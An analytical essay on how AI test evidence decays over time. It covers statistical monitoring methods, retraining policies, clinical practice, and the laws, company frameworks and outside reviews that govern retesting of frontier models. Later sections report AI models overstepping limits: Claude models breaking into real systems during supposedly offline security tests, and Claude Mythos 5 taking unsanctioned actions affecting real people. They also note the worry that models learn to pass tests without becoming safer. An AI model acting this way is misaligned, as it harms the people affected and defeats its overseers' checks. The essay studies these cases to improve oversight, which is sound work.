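Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that organisations treat test evidence as perishable. An organisation would decide how much confidence it needs in a decision, such as keeping a model in use, and renew the evidence before its confidence falls below that level. They illustrate the decline with an exponential curve:

C(t) = C₀ e^(−λt)

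where C₀ is the confidence just after testing and λ is the rate of decay. If τ is the lowest acceptable confidence, the evidence expires after

t = ln(C₀/τ) / λ

If confidence starts at 0.95 and must not fall below 0.80, evidence that decays at 2% a month lasts 8.6 months, and evidence that decays at 10% a month lasts 1.7 months. Srivastava and Sah want organisations to measure the decay rate, λ, instead of choosing a convenient interval such as a year. They stress that the curve is only an illustration and that real decay often comes in jumps, as it did for Zara.

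Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, provide data on the shape of the decline, though over much shorter periods. They studied software that adjusts itself while running but first asks a language model to approve each change. One example is a sensor network that changes its radio settings. Conditions may change before an approved action takes effect. To measure this, they used a fixed rule in five simulators to judge whether each proposed action was acceptable, both when it was proposed and several steps later.

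After eight steps, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3% in a system that assigns computing jobs to 48.4% in the sensor network. A step represents different amounts of time in different simulators, which may explain some of this ninefold difference. The shapes of the curves are more informative, because a longer or shorter step would stretch a curve without turning one shape into another. In the sensor network, about 48% of verdicts had changed after one step, and the figure was still near 48% after eight, whereas a constant rate of decay would have brought it above 99%. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, compared with 76% under constant decay.

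One likely reason is that conditions swung back and forth. The figures include actions that were unacceptable at first and became acceptable later, which an exponential curve cannot represent. Among actions that were acceptable when approved, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable after eight steps. These rates can't be used to estimate how long a safety test remains valid, because an approval that lasts for a few simulated steps is very different from a test that a developer relies on for months. They do show that an approval's age alone is not enough to tell whether it still holds.

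### Expiry by condition and by date

Shraga and colleagues also tested a rule that gives each approval its own lifetime, equal to the distance from the safety limit divided by the recent change per step. For example, if the sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets, is losing 6%, and that figure has been changing by about one percentage point a step, the approval lasts four steps. With this rule, only 0% to 1.8% of the approvals that passed had become invalid after eight steps. In the sensor network, the rule did not reduce the system's average performance, whereas a fixed age limit for all approvals reduced it by a quarter. The team measured the effect on performance in only one simulator, and a sudden jump could still make an approval invalid before its lifetime ends.

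For evidence that has to last longer, *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists, for each test result, the exact model, prompts, tools and data behind it, a review date, and the changes that would call the result into question. A minor change might need only a note or a person's confirmation, while a larger one would require a retest. Aviation rules are stricter. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a relevant change cancels a software tool's approval unless the applicant can show that the approval is still valid.

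Both approaches depend on somebody noticing the change. Zara's largest shift did not follow a logged release, so a register of changes would not have prompted a retest. The shift showed up in the regular fortnightly batches instead. Evidence about a deployed model therefore needs a review date even when nothing appears to have changed.

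## Detecting decay with few or late labels

An operator with labels for recent cases could count the model's recent mistakes on each review date. But labels may arrive months late or require an expert's time. In payment fraud, waits of 120 days or more are common, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). Statisticians have found ways to detect decay sooner or with fewer labels, but all of them depend on assumptions that can fail.

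### What inputs cannot reveal

Suppose a hospital model uses a single blood test to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the test is high in 30% of patients. When the hospital tested the model, 20% of patients with a high result deteriorated and 2% of the others did, and the model predicts exactly those rates. The following year could go two ways. In one, nothing changes. In the other, doctors start giving early treatment to everyone with a high result, and only 4% of those patients deteriorate.

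| | High results | Deteriorate, high result | Deteriorate, others | Predicted overall | Actual overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 30% | 20% | 2% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Early treatment | 30% | 4% | 2% | 7.4% | 2.6% |

The distribution of inputs, p(x), is the same in both versions, and only p(y|x) differs. Any alarm calculated from the blood tests therefore has the same chance of going off in both. If it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, it will detect the early treatment only 5% of the time. Adding more patients would not help, nor would using the model's predictions, which are calculated from the same blood tests. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument for any statistic based on inputs alone.

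If the hospital also recorded treatments, it would see a change. But the same problem would return with the next variable that nobody recorded.

### Estimating performance without labels

An operator can estimate performance without new labels by making an assumption about what has changed. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator can reweight old labelled cases to match the new mix. For example, if the share of patients with high results rises from 30% to 60%, each patient in the old data with a high result counts twice and each of the others counts 4/7 times. This works only if the old data include every kind of case that now occurs.

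Another approach estimates performance from the model's own probabilities, assuming they are still calibrated. A model that classifies 100 patients with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence should then get 150 right. In the hospital example, this method would estimate that 20% of patients with high results deteriorate, when the true figure after the change in treatment is 4%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that such estimates typically overstate performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

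Under label shift, the share of cases a model flags reveals how common the outcome has become. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients is sick, it flags

q = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

of all patients, so π = (q − 0.1)/0.7. A rise in flagged patients from 13.5% to 17% would mean that the disease had doubled from 5% to 10%. But a new scanner that caused more false alarms could produce the same rise.

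In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that operators usually cannot verify that p(y|x) has stayed the same without testing it explicitly. Such a test requires labels.

### Testing for changed inputs and outputs

A test for changed inputs compares a reference sample with a recent one. The operator chooses a measure of the difference between the samples, calculates how large that difference could plausibly be by chance if nothing had changed, and investigates if the actual difference is larger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of patients in the reference sample and 52% in the recent one are under 60, and the gap is smaller at every other age. With 500 patients in each sample, chance alone produces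 a gap above 0.086 about 5% of the time. The actual gap is 0.12, so the test signals a change.

The same test works on a model's outputs, such as its predicted risks. Unlike the usual limits for the population stability index, its threshold adjusts to the sample size. But if an operator tests each of a model's 100 inputs at the 5% level, there will be about five false alarms in each round. Tests that compare all the inputs together avoid this, but they can have little power when there are many inputs.

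A real change in inputs may also be harmless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separately testing whether performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance. If an operator collected labels for that test only after an input alarm, they would probably never check the hospital model after the change in treatment.

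### Counting rare failures

Labelling a random sample avoids assumptions about what has changed, but rare failures require very large samples. Suppose an assistant gives a seriously harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and its developer wants to know if the rate has doubled. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the required sample is approximately

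n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002, n is about 80,000. A sample of that size would contain 8 failures on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one. At one minute per conversation, labelling it would take one person about eight months of full-time work.

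Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the number of failures as continuous. An exact calculation gives about 91,000 labels. The formula also assumes the old rate is known. If the developer has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs about 185,000 labels from each period.

### Choosing which cases to label

Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed by concentrating them on cases where failures are likely. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute flags 1% of conversations, and these contain 90% of the failures. The table shows failures per 10,000 conversations.

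| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 | 0.1 | 1 |
| After known kinds of failure double | 180 | 0.2 | 2 |
| After a new kind appears that the classifier misses | 90 | 1.1 | 2 |

The developer needs only about 880 labels, all from flagged conversations, to detect a doubling of known failures. But those labels would show no change if the new kind of failure appeared. Adding 1,000 labels from unflagged conversations would help little, because there is a 90% chance that none of those conversations would contain a failure. Detecting the new kind with the same reliability would take about 27,000 labels from unflagged conversations. Stratified sampling therefore saves the most work when new failures resemble old ones.

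Some labels still have to come from cases that look safe. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could check a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has called normal, since otherwise no human would look at them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) combines human labels with those of a cheap but imperfect labeller. It similarly requires that every true failure have some chance of a human check, because the cheap labeller might miss a whole class of failures. In one experiment, a version of the method needed 896 human labels on average, compared with 3,045 when humans labelled everything, though it had to examine more sessions in total.

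### Repeated looks and false alarms

Operators usually test for decay repeatedly, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and an operator makes 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. If each check instead reuses all the earlier data, the checks are correlated and the chance is lower, about 25%. Testing at 0.25% each time would keep the overall risk below 5%, but the operator would have to decide in advance how many checks to make.

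A method called testing by betting allows any number of checks. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the failure rate has risen. For the assistant above, a bet on a rate of 2 in 10,000 against 1 in 10,000 doubles the stake after each failure and multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999 after each harmless conversation. If the rate is still 1 in 10,000, the expected stake after each conversation equals the stake before it. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the stake after every label and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm.

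If the failure rate has doubled, the stake takes roughly 80,000 labels to reach 20, about as many as the fixed sample needs. If it has tripled, about 30,000 are enough. The operator does not have to know in advance how bad the problem will be. But the stake tends to shrink while the model works well, which delays detection if the model fails later. Restarting the bet regularly solves this but weakens the guarantee.

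In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) applied these ideas to models that predict which mortgages bought by Freddie Mac will be repaid early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, but the models may still rank borrowers as well as before. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given. If 300 of 20,000 loans ended early, it calculates how likely those particular 300 were, compared with other possible sets of 300. This separates the model's baseline from the strength of the link between its scores and the outcome.

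Between January 2016 and August 2025, the stake on the link being weaker than a set tolerance never reached 20, either for a model retrained every January or for one left unchanged since 2015. A separate test of the baseline raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. Together, these results suggest correcting the baseline rather than rebuilding the model.

A third test, restarted every month, looked for any change in the link, however small. It signalled a weakening for the unchanged model in April 2018, the 28th month. The test is guaranteed only to average at least 20 months between false alarms, which on its own is weak support for an alarm at that point. But in simulations of the same months with no change in the link, it raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs.

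Xu also shows why operators should not react to every dip in the AUC. About 70% of the variance in the retrained model's monthly AUC would have occurred even with a constant link, because the loans and the number of repayments varied from month to month. The 95% interval for that figure is wide, at 48% to 100%.

### Labels that check a judge

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, combine betting with selective labelling. When a developer updates a model, another language model acts as a judge and predicts, for each prompt, whether only the new version answers correctly (+1), only the old one does (−1), or neither has the advantage (0). Human labels then correct the judge. Each label gives an estimate of the overall change in accuracy:

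Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all prompts, m is its prediction for this prompt, Y is the human label, and r is how often the method selects this prompt compared with random selection.

The usual approach, Neyman allocation, mostly selects prompts the judge is unsure about. Suppose it selects a prompt at a twentieth of the normal rate because the judge is almost certain of +1. If the human label is −1, the correction is about −2/0.05, or −40, on a scale that should run from −1 to 1. The bets have to be small enough to survive such a label, so evidence accumulates slowly even if no such label ever appears. In the researchers' tests, this approach required more labels when a 99.9% accurate judge replaced one that was 93.3% accurate.

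Their own method selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the human label could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than every alternative in simulations and on two collections of questions. However, Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that correcting a judge's predictions with randomly chosen labels saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

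### Score vectors before the mortgage crisis

Labels can also reveal more than an error rate. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor how each new case would change the model's parameters. For a logistic regression, the score vector of one customer is

s = (y − p)x

where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, p is the predicted probability, and x lists the customer's characteristics. Fitting the model makes these vectors average zero over the training data. If the average later moves away from zero, different parameters would fit better.

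Suppose the imaginary lender from the first section approves everyone with a predicted risk below 20%. After concept drift reverses which of its two groups is riskier, it still approves everyone and 10% still default, so the error rate has not changed. But the self-employed, half of all applicants, now default at 8% instead of the predicted 15%. The average score for that characteristic moves from zero to 0.5 × (0.08 − 0.15), or −0.035, so it shows the drift even though the error rate does not.

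In practice, single vectors are noisy, so the method keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent customers:

zₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

It then measures how far this average is from its normal value, allowing for correlations between the characteristics, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit set using data from an earlier period.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company from 2003 to 2008. They trained a logistic regression on data from 2003 to 2005, used 2006 to set the alarm limit, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. With λ at 0.001, the average mainly reflected the latest thousand or so customers. The score-vector alarm went off consistently from about March 2007, and an alarm based on the error rate from about January 2008, ten months later. A neural network gave very similar results.

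The dates allow for label delay. A customer counted as a defaulter on the day they defaulted, and as a good customer only after nine months without a default. The March 2007 alarm therefore used information that the company could have had at the time.

Still, this evidence comes from one company during one crisis. One of the clearest changes was that customers with the same characteristics defaulted more often, which had begun by about June 2006, within the year used to set the alarm limit. Comparing predicted with actual defaults might also have caught this early, but the main experiment compared monitoring score vectors only with monitoring the error rate. The alarm can also go off when only the mix of customers changes, because that can make the scores more variable. Charts of individual parameters help to rule this out, and also showed that an older credit score was losing its predictive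 value.

### When to retrain

Once an operator detects decay, it has to decide whether the decay justifies an update. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained boosted trees on loans made before 2010 and tested each policy on loans made from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to the previous year's outcomes, cost 1 unit, and retraining on the previous three years cost 5.

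The selective policy measured how far applicants had drifted. It left the model unchanged after a small drift and recalibrated it after a moderate drift if its calibration was poor. After a large drift, it retrained the model and also recalibrated it if its performance was poor. In the table, instability is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

| Policy | Cost | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Instability |
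|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Update selectively | 12 | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The selective policy achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. The saving may be larger, because the paper gives a total cost of 12 units, but the one retraining and two recalibrations it lists should add up to 7. The 5-unit difference equals the cost of one retraining, so the total may include the initial training.

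Rahman and Tabassum also conclude that selective updates made the model more stable, but the evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals for instability are 0.026 to 0.069 for selective updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. They also chose the drift limits using the same nine years on which they reported the results. Their measure counts improvements as instability, and yearly retraining did slightly better on a version meant to count only deterioration. A selective policy with one fewer recalibration had a calibration error of 0.026, almost as low as with yearly retraining, but they preferred the policy with one more because it was more stable. A lender that sets interest rates from predicted risks might well prefer the one with the lower calibration error.

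The study also assumes that each year's outcomes are available immediately. The model for 2015 used loans from 2012 to 2014, many of which would still have been open. A real lender would have had to wait for those loans to end or correct for the missing defaults, and all the policies that update the model might have done worse.

### Monitoring in hospitals

Practice in clinical AI is far behind these methods. Dolin and colleagues cite a review finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. That review, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), examined the public approval documents of 692 devices and found that those for 62 included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Some of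 the other devices may have had plans that the documents left out, and hospitals can monitor devices themselves.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, though most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails staff every day about technical failures. Each week the team reviews how often each algorithm ran and whether patients or scanner settings have changed. Once a year it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for feedback.

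Most of the problems they report could be detected without labels. Two algorithms suddenly stopped running, one because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the scans no longer reached it. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on images from a new type of scanner because the images were too large or their slices too thin. Without its output, specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19.

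An algorithm that runs normally but outlines the wrong region is harder to catch, and the clinic relies on staff to notice and report it. For three algorithms, specialists correct the outlines as part of their normal work, and the team keeps the corrected versions as labels. Collecting labels this way takes little extra work, but it lasts only while people keep checking the output.

Missing and late inputs can also give a warning before outcomes arrive. *Validation is not enough* studied four clinical systems. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a model of general deterioration and two to eight weeks for one that supports diagnosis, but missing inputs were visible immediately. Confirming that a model's calibration had worsened still required the outcomes.

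### Open-ended text

Dolin and colleagues leave out generative models because monitoring is still unsolved even for models that predict a defined outcome. Some of the methods also work for generative models, though. A developer can convert prompts into lists of numbers and test whether these have changed, which would reveal new languages or topics but not whether the replies have become worse.

Measures of a model's replies can be misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that language models became less accurate when their prompts included the earlier conversation, even though their text scored higher on coherence and stability. None of the early-warning methods the paper tested met its criteria. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, which are no longer current, but fluent text can hide errors in any model.

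Score vectors are difficult to apply directly to an assistant because they require a correct answer, y, and a request for advice can have many good replies. They are better suited to the classifiers that filter the assistant's conversations, since those have a defined outcome.

Random samples, stratified samples and betting all work if reviewers can turn a reply into a label, for example by deciding whether it breaks a written rule. When failures are rare, even small reviewing errors can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless replies as failures. If the true failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the measured rate rises only from about 11 to 12 in 10,000. Detecting that change takes about 700,000 labels, compared with 80,000 without the reviewing errors. A careful second review of every reply marked as a failure would remove most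 of these errors with little extra work, because so few replies are marked, but it would not recover failures that the first reviewer missed.

Careful reviewers sometimes disagree because the right answer is disputed, such as over how firmly an assistant should urge someone to see a doctor. The developer can then treat disagreement as part of the result by measuring the share of reviewers who object to a reply. Zhou and colleagues allow human labels to vary in this way, but their guarantee applies only to the labels the reviewers gave, and a different panel might reach another decision. It also does not protect against reviewers becoming stricter over time.

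## Rules and commitments for retesting frontier models

The developer of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, mostly decides when to retest it, but laws and published company commitments now require some retesting. The trigger may be a date, a change to the model, a gain in its capabilities, an incident, or a change in its users and uses. A change in users and uses is easy to overlook. In the invented example of an assistant used by a growing share of minors, the model stayed the same, and its failure rate could double without any single incident standing out.

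### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole, and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

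The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A signatory must give the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to think something has seriously weakened the explanation, it must repeat the full risk assessment.

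The examples of such grounds include an incident or near miss, new capabilities (from further training, extra tools or more computing power per answer), and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. They also include a material change in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives new releases and significant updates as examples of when the process applies, but the text also covers a model that has not been updated.

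The Code also requires a developer to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have stayed the same. This exemption applies even if the population the model serves has changed. The developer must still act on a material change in use, but somebody must first notice the change and judge it to be material, and the Code gives no figure for what counts as material. An older model can also drop out of the six-month rule once its developer sells more capable ones, however many people still use it.

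It is uncertain whether a rise in minors' share of use from 2% to 15% would count. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Harm to public mental health is only an example of a further risk to consider. An appendix lists the number of users as a possible source of risk but does not mention their ages or languages.

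Article 72 of the AI Act sets a broader monitoring duty for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring. Their providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, which comes close to a general duty to look for validity decay. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2027 for most of these systems.

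### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares the law with the EU Code.

| Trigger | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
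|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Updated model report every six months, with exemptions; framework review every year | Framework review every year; regular summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use |
| Change to the model | Full reassessment before release of the change, if it is material | New public report for a substantially modified model |
| Gain in capability | Full reassessment, if material | Left to the developer's framework |
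| Incident | Report within 2 to 15 days; reassessment if it undermines the case for the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Change in users or uses | Material change in use; types of user not named | Not named |

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires developers to retest a model when different people start using it or when people use it differently.

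Both states leave much of the detail to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly treats company frameworks as a way to hold developers to account. California, for instance, requires the framework to explain how the developer decides whether it has modified a model enough to need a new report. Companies are legally bound by the triggers they set, so a demanding trigger exposes them to more legal risk than a vague one.

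### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

Anthropic relies most on elapsed time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months, and the company published reports in February and August. According to the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had changed the policy again since the previous report, updating its capability thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as the rules on which dates a report covers. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but a company that sets its own triggers for retesting can also change them.

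The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that might reach a dangerous level of capability. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Of the three, this comes closest to a trigger based on use. But it depends on a decision by OpenAI, and the spread of ChatGPT among children or into new languages needed no such decision.

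The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An unchanged model would not meet either condition.

All three frameworks focus on severe harms that depend on what a model can do, so it makes sense to base retesting on capabilities. Harms that depend on who is asking need other triggers for retesting. For example, OpenAI developed its tests for emotional reliance because it noticed how people were using ChatGPT.

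### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have begun to check some of these assessments. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The argument covered models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model.

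The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They could not rule out misalignment, found the report "far from adequate" for doing so, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The withheld examples also made the company's monitoring look weaker than it had from the public evidence.

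How long the low estimate stays valid depends on the reason for it. An estimate that rests on safeguards might carry over to a stronger model with the same safeguards, but one that rests on limited capabilities no longer holds once those capabilities grow, so a gain in capability is the right trigger for retesting. The review appeared 97 days after the date the assessment covered, which is a long time if much stronger models arrive every few months.

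METR has since had much closer access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

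Closer access did not let the public see more of the evidence. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and say where those conclusions depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they did in October, when the reviewers saw less but could publish everything they wrote.

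These reviews examined the developer's case about dangerous capabilities and misalignment, much of which concerns how Anthropic's own staff use the models. None of them tested whether a model still suited its users. A similar arrangement could cover public use if the evaluators could also sample recent conversations.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating frontier models as the United States regulates aircraft, with compulsory outside technical testing and the power to block or reverse a release. The power to reverse a release matters because retesting a deployed model achieves little if nobody can withdraw it when it fails.

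Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and suggests a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside each company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's October review came out 67 days after Anthropic's risk report, so a review at that pace would take up most of the wait. These measures mainly respond to gains in capability. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

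*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". The charge is that established companies favour costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. A revenue threshold like California's would weaken this objection by sparing small developers, but it would not help a company just large enough to be covered.

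Others doubt Anthropic's commitment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints that the company had abandoned its promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would also have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei defends the policy change as necessary for flexibility. The complaints are a reason to put triggers into law, where the company cannot revise them on its own. They do not show that compulsory testing is a bad idea, because they are about Anthropic's record.

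Cotra (2026) raised a more technical objection before the November essay. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and training may have taught models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Risk is also hard to bound even a few months ahead. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and still learn little about the risk. The objection is weaker for many failures caused by a change in users. Reviewers can judge whether a reply to a distressed teenager breaks a written rule, so companies can retest for that kind of failure before a science of misalignment exists.

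Congress may take up the subject soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and that their leaders have called for legislation, though the White House may resist.

### Fixed dates or events

Testing on fixed dates has the advantage that nobody has to notice anything first. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, a test every six months will find it after three months on average and six at most, provided the test covers that fault.

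Incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The company disclosed three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A rule requiring retesting after an incident could not have worked during those seven months because nobody knew the incident had happened.

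Scheduled reports can also reveal faults that no event has exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August risk report, filters against biological weapons were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. But scheduling a report does not ensure that faults are fixed. The filters had been off for about nine months when Anthropic published its February report, and they stayed off for another two months.

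Regular dates also make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. If each company had chosen its own dates, differences in their results might have reflected how recently each had updated its models.

A fixed interval doesn't account for how quickly different things change. Aadhaar uses one schedule for both faces and irises, which go out of date at very different speeds. US bank regulators dropped their yearly minimum in SR 26-2 and now let each bank choose its own interval. A developer that tests every six months may waste effort on a stable use, such as translating letters, and still test months too late when a new feature suddenly attracts children.

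Events can prompt a much more focused test. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined those runs in detail. It came out 80 days after the institute's report, so even this well-publicised event did not produce an immediate reassessment.

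A change in users could be a trigger too if the developer attached a number to it. In the invented example, the model fails in 0.1% of adults' conversations and 1% of minors' conversations. If w is the share of conversations that come from minors, then

overall failure rate = 0.1% + 0.9% × w

If the developer decides in advance that the overall rate must not exceed 0.15%, the rate reaches that limit when w is 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. The developer could retest when w reaches 4%, which would leave time to act. This works only while the failure rate within each group stays the same, and a change in how minors use the assistant could alter their failure rate without changing w. Periodic tests on recent conversations from each group would detect that. The two kinds of trigger therefore work best together. Events can bring the next test forward, and a fixed date sets the latest time for it, even if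 the model has not changed.

### Approving updates in advance

If retesting shows that a model needs an update, the update also needs to be assessed. For medical devices, the FDA can do part of that assessment in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, a manufacturer asks for approval of specified future changes when it applies to sell the device.

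In its December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol that sets out which data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version has to pass, and how the update will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one, and the manufacturer normally cannot use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

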